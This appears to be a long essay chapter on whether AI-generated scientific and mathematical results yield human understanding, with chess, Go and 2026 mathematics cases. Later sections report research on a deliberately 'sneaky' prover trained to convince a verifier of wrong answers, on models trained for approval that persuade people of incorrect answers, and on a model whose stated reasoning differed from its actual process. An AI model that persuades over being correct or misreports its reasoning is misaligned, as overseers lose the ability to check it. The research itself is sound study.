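De Regt later argued in a book that science cannot achieve its aims without intelligible theories. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he reasons that science aims to give correct explanations, and that scientists can construct these only with theories they find intelligible. The review objects that some empiricists value explanations only as a means to correct predictions. By their standard, the oracle would already have met all of science's aims. De Regt's account describes well what the oracle leaves out, but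 it assumes that explanation is an aim of science.

### Why telling someone is not enough

Even an oracle that gave reasons might not give its users understanding. In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that understanding consists partly of abilities. Suppose a metallurgist tells Clara that her steel will crack at −40 °C because the cold makes it harder for layers of atoms to slide past one another, so the steel breaks instead of bending. Clara now knows, on good authority, why it will crack. On Hills's account, she understands why only if she can follow this explanation, put it in her own words, and reason from the cause to the result and back.

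She must also be able to do this in similar cases. If she learns that the layers in copper slide easily even in extreme cold, she should be able to conclude that copper will bend. People do not usually gain an ability by hearing a fact. Hearing that swimmers kick, for example, does not teach someone to swim.

People often pass on understanding by testimony, which can complete a listener's understanding if she already has most of the necessary abilities. Someone who hears that a house burned down because of faulty wiring understands immediately because she already knows how a bad wire can start a fire. A metallurgist would therefore gain more understanding than Clara from the same sentence.

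Understanding also comes in degrees. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* suggests measuring it roughly by the range of changes in circumstances whose effects a person can predict, and adds that a scientist must be able to explain what she knows. Someone using an oracle could report the effect of any change, but only by asking the oracle about each one.

### Adapting a result

People who use a result without knowing why it works may be unable to adapt it or tell when it will stop working. From 1795 the British navy gave its sailors lemon juice, which almost eliminated scurvy, although nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to limes from the West Indies, which seemed as good because they were as sour. Lime juice contained only about a quarter as much of the vitamin, and processing destroyed some of that. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so few sailors went without fresh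 food long enough to reveal the mistake. In 1876 scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition that had sailed the year before with lime juice, and some doctors later decided that tainted meat caused the disease.

A computer might find the best battery material yet, and this could transform the industry. Krenn and colleagues argue that chemists would not have gained understanding unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without another computation.

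People who don't understand a result can ask again when the case changes, but only if they suspect that the change matters. A trial of lime juice would have exposed the navy's mistake without anyone knowing about vitamins, and someone with a perfect oracle could have asked about limes. But naval doctors thought acid cured scurvy, so they had no reason to suspect that limes might be different. Asking again is also less useful with a real AI system, because a new case may be exactly where it goes wrong. AlphaFold kept placing ATP in the enzyme CDK2 after researchers had removed everything that held it there.

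In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "intellectual debt" for the gap in understanding that builds up when people use answers before they can explain them. The name recalls technical debt, the future work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. Doctors have long prescribed drugs, such as metformin, before anyone could explain how they worked. Zittrain worries that intellectual debts become harder to manage as they combine. Drugs that nobody understands may interact, and only testing can show which ones do. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, while 200 drugs make 19,900 pairs. A pharmacologist who knows how the drugs work can predict many of the interactions without testing every combination.

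In one of Zittrain's examples, two booksellers used programs to price a used biology textbook on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price at 99.83 percent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059 percent of the first's. Together they raised the price by about 27 percent each round, until the cheaper copy cost $1.7 million. Anyone could have understood either rule, so the example is better evidence of the danger of combining systems that nobody has examined together than of the danger of opacity.

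Intellectual debt can also be worth having. General anaesthesia went unexplained for more than a century, and surgical patients were much better off with it. Lemon juice saved many sailors' lives before anyone could say why. The navy erred when it changed the remedy as if it knew what made it work. The lack of an explanation is therefore a reason to keep looking for one and to test any change carefully in the meantime, but it is seldom a reason to refuse a treatment that works.

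### Noticing mistakes

Heidari and Mohseni argue that a community needs understanding to find and correct failures, including failures of the systems it relies on. If people can check an AI only by asking the same AI, they have no independent check.

Park (2026) gives an example in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay urging the United States to fund mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A research team then asked an automated system to translate the disproof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The argument needed number theory that was missing from Lean's libraries, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team completed a translation by assuming the two deepest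 results without proof. Only someone who knows the subject can see how much each version established.

The reply is that people are not especially good at finding mistakes. Referees never became certain of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, while readers using AI models found problems in Masullo's draft within hours. Machines may soon do most of this checking better than people. Someone would still have to judge whether a formal statement or an experiment addresses the question people meant to ask, but a few specialists can do this for everyone else, as long as their field keeps training new ones.

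Some evidence suggests that training can suffer. Heidari and Mohseni cite a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which people learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI assistance later understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at finding bugs, and they did not save a significant amount of time. This loss does not depend on the AI making errors.

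Even a perfect oracle can give a harmful answer if its user asks the wrong question. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. If a doctor had asked an oracle whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, the correct answer would have been yes, but the doctor needed to ask whether they reduced deaths.

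This example only partly supports the case for understanding. The doctors' explanation of why the drugs should save lives misled them. They discovered their mistake by counting deaths, which required no theory of the heart.

### Choosing the next question

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier understood the theory well enough to ask whether an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. If astronomers had relied on an oracle that always gave the correct position of Uranus, nothing would have suggested another planet. People who don't understand a subject may not know what to ask next, and a perfect predictor would remove the surprises that often prompt new questions.

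One reply is that machines may be able to choose questions too. AI systems already suggest hypotheses, and Heidari and Mohseni consider an AI that knows human values perfectly and could set research priorities better than funders do now. They answer that people form their values partly by deliberating, so values are not fixed facts to be discovered. In their comparison, even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who deliberated and voted.

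This is a good reason for people to keep control of the goals of research, but it has little to do with understanding science. Patients can decide they want better pain relief more than a cure for baldness without knowing any biology. Choosing experiments that will lead to better pain relief does require knowledge of biology, but a machine might make that choice. Scientific understanding affects the choice of goals mainly by showing people new ones. Nobody could have asked for a drug that kills bacteria before someone worked out that bacteria cause disease.

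Relying on AI for questions could also make research less varied. Heidari and Mohseni cite a 2026 study by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, which found that AI use was associated with a narrower range of topics across science. Heidari and Mohseni point out that this evidence concerns current tools, and that more capable systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods.

### Understanding for its own sake

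In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the mathematician William Thurston wrote that his profession aims to advance *human* understanding of mathematics. He thought this explained the unease about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians had little serious doubt about the theorem, but they wanted a proof they could understand.

Thurston had seen that results can come faster than understanding. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he was solving all its open problems. He came to believe that his colleagues had wanted his ways of thinking more than his theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort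 into helping others understand them.

Part of the loss in this story is practical, since a field that people leave produces fewer results. To test whether understanding is also good in itself, we can compare two worlds with the same medicines, machines and lifespans. People in the first know why things work, while people in the second know only what an oracle has told them. Many people would rather live in the first. If they still prefer it after setting aside every practical advantage, they value understanding for its own sake.

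Others will object that if AI could cure a disease years sooner, more people would die while we insisted that humans lead the research. Most people already understand very little science, and few of them feel deprived. Those who enjoy understanding things can still pursue it, just as people still run although cars are faster.

The objection seems right about cures, since nobody should have to wait for a medicine so that a biologist can have the satisfaction of explaining it. It is less convincing in pure mathematics, where many theorems have no urgent use. If nobody ever applied or understood a theorem about foliations, it would be hard to say what anyone had gained from its proof.

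### Mistaken confidence

A scientist who knows that she does not understand a result can look for an explanation. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, worry that AI will make people less likely to notice what they do not understand. They describe three illusions:

- Explanatory depth: a scientist whose model predicts something with 97 percent accuracy believes that she understands it better than she does.
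- Exploratory breadth: scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools.
- Objectivity: scientists believe that an AI has no point of view, or can represent every point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. Tools have narrowed research before. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers used more questionnaires and observed behaviour less often, because questionnaires are easier to put online. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) points out that this worry applies even when researchers don't consciously defer to an AI on a particular question.

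Messeri and Crockett's argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how using AI affects scientists. They support the argument with earlier experiments, many of which did not involve AI. In one, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked.

Later studies have tested parts of the argument. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) compared ways of learning with a chatbot in a study of 85 people. Those who used an ordinary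 chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least, and one participant said you "don't use that much brain cells" with it. People learned more from designs that made them think more, for example by giving them hints.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people who labelled texts for a subjective task, found less cause for concern. Labellers who saw an AI's suggestions felt they understood the task better than those who did not, and they did not fail significantly more checks of their understanding. Overall, labellers failed about 12 percent of the checks. But the checks were basic and could have missed a loss of deeper understanding.

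Together, these studies make the first illusion plausible, especially when a chatbot supplies complete answers. But people can overestimate their test scores without overestimating their understanding, and none of the studies shows an experienced scientist mistaking a good prediction for an explanation.

There is less evidence about the second illusion. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that nobody had directly tested whether AI agents that carry out whole studies make research more uniform. It describes the agents it examined as diverse in their methods but vulnerable in their interpretations. The diversity of methods counts somewhat against Messeri and Crockett's fear, but agents that use many statistical methods could still neglect questions that require months of living with the people under study.

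### Depending on people and on machines

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They argue that science should still aim at "durable collective human understanding". By this they mean that a community can explain, predict and contest claims about the world, and can pass these abilities on to new members. Researchers should therefore delegate a task to AI only if the community can still understand and challenge the results and keeps the skills to do so.

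One objection is that scientists have always depended on knowledge they do not have themselves, as Hardwig showed. The philosopher Jakob Ortmann argues that scientists can likewise rely on AI as long as people have established that it is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a scientist relies on a colleague, at least one member of the community understands the result and can answer questions about it, whereas there may be no one who understands an AI's output.

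They give a similar answer to the objection that scientists already rely on work they couldn't do themselves. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do their statistics by hand. But when scientists stopped doing such tasks, specialists and toolmakers usually still understood them. AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it, and it can also take over the checking.

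These replies identify a real difference between relying on a colleague and relying on an AI. They will not persuade someone who wants only reliable answers, because they assume that the community ought to understand. Heidari and Mohseni concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge.

The opposing view is that cures, proofs and forecasts are worth having no matter who understands them. A patient recovers just as well if no pharmacologist can explain the drug. Even Deutsch concedes that a complete and perfect weather forecast might be almost as satisfactory as a theory of the weather. But he adds that real forecasts are imperfect, so it is useful to know the reasons behind them. For example, he would take more precautions if tomorrow's wind were expected to come from a distant hurricane rather than a nearby area of high pressure.

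In practice, the two sides can agree about most cases. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment found by an AI as soon as trials showed it worked. They ask scientists to label such a finding as verified but not yet understood, and to say when an argument relies on one. Funders would then pay people to explain these findings, starting with those that would do serious harm if they failed or that many other findings depend on.

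The remaining disagreement is about money, since funders can't spend the same money on explaining a treatment that works and on finding another. Giving priority to the failures that could do the most harm is a sensible way to limit that expense. Their rule for emergencies is less practical, because it would let researchers skip the work of understanding only after a democratic decision, and an epidemic might spread before one is made.

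### Skill with a tool

Some philosophers think that using AI can increase understanding. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, defines pragmatic understanding as having the skills to manipulate a system to achieve one's goals, and deserving credit for having learned them. He distinguishes skills, such as a radiologist's trained eye for tumours, from mere abilities, such as ordinary eyesight. In his view, AI systems have remarkable abilities but no skills, because they are not responsible for what they can do. But people who learn to use these systems gain skills, so a laboratory that uses AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding.

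Stuart is right that people still gain valuable skills from using a tool they cannot understand. A biologist who has worked with AlphaFold for years knows when to distrust its predictions and which experiments they can support. Stuart also argues that explanation requires such skills, so practice with AlphaFold may help her explain how a protein works.

But skill with a tool does not guarantee understanding of its subject. Stuart says that users gain pragmatic understanding primarily of the tool, and only indirectly of whatever they use it on. The pupil who learned long multiplication by drill seems to meet his definition, since he worked hard for a skill that reliably gets him the right product, but he still cannot say why one row moves to the left. A biologist may be very good at using AlphaFold and still need some chemistry to see that the altered CDK2 could no longer hold ATP.

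## Turning machine results into human understanding

People who use a machine to solve a problem may also hope to learn something about the subject from it. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes two ways of using a computer. In *cognitive outsourcing*, a person hands over a problem and gets back an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go. In *cognitive transformation*, the computer gives the person new ways to represent problems, which become part of how they think.

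Their model for cognitive transformation is René Descartes's 1637 method of turning geometry into algebra. To find where the line y = x meets the circle x² + y² = 2, a student can replace y with x, get 2x² = 2, and conclude that they meet where x is 1 or −1. Once she has learned to treat curves as equations, she can apply the idea to other curves, including ones Descartes never drew.

Carter and Nielsen's main example from AI is a tool for designing fonts. A neural network learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a letter with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 pixels in its image. To make a letter bolder, the tool averages the descriptions of some bold fonts, subtracts the average for some ordinary ones, and adds a little of the difference to the letter's description. Simply thickening the lines of a capital A would fill in the white triangle at the top. The tool also lowers the crossbar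 and keeps the triangle open, as professional designers do.

A user could make good bold letters with this tool for years without noticing the rule about white space, and would then be outsourcing the work. The same program can therefore support either kind of use, depending on what its user learns from it. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that the rule is only implicit in the network, and would like future tools to make such principles explicit.

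### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for ideas that people could learn from a machine, because programs have long been stronger than any human player. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could still find many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

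When AlphaZero analyzes a position, it explores many continuations and selects one. At each step, its network represents the board as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the selected continuation than along inferior ones, using as few of the numbers as possible, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61 percent against the other, so these positions tended to involve things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

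Most candidates were useless or familiar, and the researchers used two tests to remove them:

- Teachability: they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished one, trained it on example positions for one concept, and tested it on new examples. They kept the concept only if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The selection at this stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
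- Novelty: they tried to rebuild each remaining pattern from patterns found in grandmasters' games, and again from patterns found in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed another 27.1 percent.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. The novelty test is indirect, since a pattern may be rare in grandmasters' games even if some grandmasters know the idea.

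One surviving concept involved a bishop move. A grandmaster put the bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first attacked with it, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, so a few moves later White could give up its queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have left White losing.

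### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The grandmasters first tried the puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

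| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

These numbers are too small to prove much on their own. If the grandmasters had learned nothing, and each was as likely to do worse as better the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. But if scores changed by whole puzzles in the pattern they describe, the ordinary standard error across 13 concepts cannot be below about 0.3. The gain is still probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than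 a standard error of 0.12 would make it.

The study also had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers were often surprising, and so looked harder for surprising moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less likely to do this. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated positions. They did run this comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, and the concept-specific examples worked better.

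Players sometimes made mistakes even when they had seen the idea. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then talked themselves out of it.

The grandmasters' comments are better evidence of understanding than their scores. One explained that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared an advance on the other side of the board. The final puzzles tested the same idea in new positions. Nobody systematically tested whether the players could say what would change if a piece stood elsewhere. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would help them explore such questions.

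Pierucci and colleagues worry that a model may use distinctions for which people have no words. The experiment also shows a way around this problem, because the grandmasters learned from examples, much as children learn what a dog is. This works only when people can recognise the pattern after seeing enough examples.

### Go players after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go is observational, but there is far more of it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and programs of similar strength soon became freely available. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have chosen. Players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these became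 associated with better play.

This could mean that players had gained new ideas, but it could also be copying. A move that a professional memorised from a program would count as new if no earlier player had tried it. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, who also studied professional Go, found that the improvement was greatest early in the game and among younger players. Memorised moves are most useful early in the game, before the players reach a position that neither has studied. But uncertainty is also greatest then, so new ideas would help most then too.

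Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it found one. The American amateur Kellin Pelrine studied the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without a computer's help during play. He slowly surrounded one of the program's groups of stones while drawing its play to other parts of the board. The idea came from a machine, but Pelrine could explain it and use it against an opponent whose moves he could not know in advance.

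### The unit distance problem

Mathematicians learned less directly from machines in 2026, because someone usually had to rework the proof before others could learn from it. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May is the best-documented case.

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when there are n points on a plane. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős did better with finer grids. If neighbouring points are one fifth of a unit apart, a step of five points along a row has length 1, and so does a step of three points across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside this grid has 12 others at distance 1, compared with four in the ordinary grid. Still finer grids raise this to 16, 32 and so on, but they need many more points, so the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured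 that no arrangement could do much better.

The disproof starts from an explanation of his grids in which each point is a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The prime number 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the step of three across and four up. Other primes that factor this way supply other steps of length 1, but they require a finer grid. The AI used a series of larger and larger number systems in which the same primes split into more and more factors, so the number of steps of length 1 grows fast enough to outweigh the drawbacks. These systems correspond to grids in many dimensions, where each coordinate is a complex number and every such step has length 1 in each coordinate. Keeping just one coordinate therefore gives points on a plane, and points joined by a step are still one unit apart.

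OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May together with a companion paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company had given the problem to its model two weeks earlier, so the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper did so in at most about two weeks. They saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not its original output.

*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler proof than the AI's, which takes up about four pages and relies on some known theorems. The AI had used many primes at once and had to balance their number carefully against other quantities. After reading its argument, Will Sawin of Princeton realised that one prime was enough, and the paper uses 101 as an example. The AI had also chosen a less convenient series of number systems, and Alon,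 Bloom and their seven colleagues could not fully reconstruct why.

The nine mathematicians could also say where the ideas came from. The number systems go back to work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s, and another key step resembles a method of Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of the nine, told Scientific American that the AI had not credited similar ideas in the literature, which would be malpractice for a person who knew of them. She also thought the group would have found a counterexample if they had spent the time looking for one. Most experts had instead believed Erdős and tried to prove him right.

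Sawin's later work is good evidence that he understood the argument. The example in the companion paper has about n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is roughly 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Doubling the average number of partners per point would require multiplying the number of points by a number with nearly 5 × 10³⁶ digits. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin raised δ to 0.014114, which reduces that factor to about 2 × 10²¹. Senger had got stuck on his attempt to lower the upper limit years before, and released it unfinished because of the new interest in the problem.

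According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), two Lean versions of the proof run to 14,831 and about 33,000 lines, and both assume two earlier theorems without proving them. A mathematician who wants to know why the conjecture fails will read the four-page proof instead.

Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory has more to do with arrangements of points than anyone had suspected. He expects number theorists to try similar ideas on other problems in geometry.

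### The Jacobian conjecture

In July an AI found a counterexample to a conjecture that Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials to calculate where to send each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be undone by subtracting x² from the second coordinate, so no two points go to the same place. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo it.

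Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, reports that the counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so the output alone doesn't show which of the three was the input. Levent Alpöge, who later released the full Riemann proof, announced the counterexample on a Sunday, and someone had checked it in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up on Monday. The formula is a certificate, like Cole's factors, because anyone who knows calculus can check it by working out the determinant and substituting the three points.

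This left people with very little to learn from. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that he could check the answer but that it "would be nice to be able to tell a story". Buzzard described understanding as making something fit in your brain so well that you could work it out again from the idea. Mathematicians wanted an idea of this kind for the counterexample, one that would give them a reason to expect such a map to exist.

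Terence Tao set out to reconstruct one in an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes thousands of words of work within weeks of the announcement. Tao concluded that the AI was "highly unlikely" to have found the map by brute force, which suggests the formula has a structure that people could discover and perhaps use elsewhere. This is a smaller gain than that of the unit distance paper, which gave readers a complete argument and a way to vary it.

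Tao used one AI to help him understand what another had produced, but he chose the questions and could judge the answers. Alberto, who is not a mathematician, could not follow Tao's conclusion, so an explanation that works for a specialist may be of little use to anyone else.

### Zeros of the zeta function

The next month Anthropic announced a result about the zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them all. A research version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 percent. An employee who is not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model worked together for a day and a half and found the new bound.

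Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the paper Claude wrote and produced a shorter note for experts. Anthropic does not say how long this took them. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper. Claude helped another Anthropic employee produce a version in Lean.

According to Anthropic's explanation of the result, Claude's main idea was to combine several recent papers with work by Enrico Bombieri from 2000 and set up an expression in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off it contribute negative ones. Earlier mathematicians had not treated both kinds of zeros together in this way. An inequality then sets a minimum number of positive directions.

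A small example shows how such an inequality can work. Suppose ten numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 15. The positive ones must add up to at least 10, so if there are k of them, their squares must add up to at least 100/k. That cannot be more than 15, so k must be at least 7. The two totals are therefore enough to show that most of the numbers are positive, without identifying any of them.

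The main insight is that mathematicians already had the pieces and could have combined them. Anthropic does not expect this method to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The company has an interest in presenting its model's work favorably, but it published the papers and the code, so other mathematicians can judge the result and the explanation.

Explanations do not always come so quickly. Later in August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, roughly a consistent way to label its points with triples of complex numbers. Mathematicians had sought one since 1947. Alpöge had written the paper, which was nearly 100 pages long, with Claude. A Stanford mathematician found it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a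 clearer account and did the calculations himself. Someone else had a version formally checked, but mathematicians were still working out how that version related to Alpöge's argument.

In all these cases except perhaps the Jacobian counterexample, specialists found that the machine had used ideas close to ones they knew. That made the results much easier to explain than a proof in wholly unfamiliar terms would be. But there may soon be too many results to explain. If each took one expert two weeks, 300 results would take one person about 12 years. The biologist Matthew Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), warns that useful discoveries could be lost among output that nobody has time to interpret. He wants developers to build systems that explain findings rather than make them.

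### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also try to train a model to write clearer answers in the first place. In prover-verifier training, a strong model, the prover, earns rewards for solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school arithmetic problems:

1. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
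2. They trained a larger prover in two roles. In its helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In its sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They trained the verifier again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and repeated the process.

The sneaky role matters because a verifier that had seen only honest mistakes might be easy to fool. As training went on, people with little time to check judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. They also missed more of the errors in the sneaky solutions.

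A prover rewarded only for correct answers got more problems right than the one that wrote clearer solutions, but people found its solutions harder to check. They made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging heavily optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. The researchers called the loss of accuracy that comes with clearer solutions a "legibility tax".

Later models show a similar tension in the reasoning they write before answering. In 2025 Arun Jose examined 14 such models and found that many wrote passages that neither people nor other models could read, then gave a clear final answer. In one test, accuracy fell by 53 percent when a model could use only the readable parts of its reasoning. But when Jose compared repeated attempts at the same question, the more readable ones were no less accurate. So unreadable reasoning may sometimes help a model, but correct answers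 do not always depend on it.

A model might avoid much of the tax by solving a problem first and then explaining the solution. The 2026 results suggest this can work. Claude later revised its paper on the zeta function to make the proof clearer. It also wrote the much shorter, annotated versions of the Riemann proof under the direction of Anthropic's staff.

A solution can also be easy to check but hard to understand. A Lean kernel is a very simple checker, and a model rewarded only for satisfying it could produce 17 million lines that nobody could follow. A small language model is a better stand-in for a human reader, but it too might approve every line of a solution whose main idea a person would miss. To reward understanding, developers would have to measure what readers can do after reading a solution.

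### Explanations that persuade

The most hopeful view is that AI will become as good at explaining as at discovering. It has some advantages over a human teacher. It can try a dozen explanations without losing patience, start from what a particular reader knows, and answer questions at any hour. Tao's exchange with GPT-5.6 shows how useful AI explanations can already be to an expert.

People may mistake a satisfying explanation for a good one. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of findings in psychology. Adding irrelevant information about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to people without expertise, but not to experts. A model rewarded for satisfying its readers could learn to add whatever has the same effect.

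In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on people's approval of their answers. The models became better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at reading-comprehension questions or programming problems. People with a few minutes to check wrongly accepted incorrect answers 24 percent more often on the reading questions and 18 percent more often on the programming problems. An explanation can also convince people without being right. A bad explanation of a right answer may be harder to detect than a wrong answer, because using the answer may never give the reader reason to doubt the explanation.

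An AI's explanation can also differ from the way it found the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how one of their models added 36 and 59. One route in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the usual method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

The machine's account of its process was false, but it was a good explanation of why the answer is 95, and a child could learn addition from it. People who want to understand arithmetic, chess or prime numbers need a correct account of the subject, which does not have to match what happened inside the machine. To know whether to trust the machine on the next problem, however, they need a true account of its process, because the usual method of addition does not show where the machine's two routes might go wrong.

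Readers can check what they have learned from an AI by using it without the AI's help. The grandmasters had to find moves in positions they had never seen, and Pelrine had to win games. Sawin replaced many primes with one and got a much better bound. Someone who has enjoyed an explanation without understanding it will usually fail at tasks like these, but she can use the failure to work out what to ask next.
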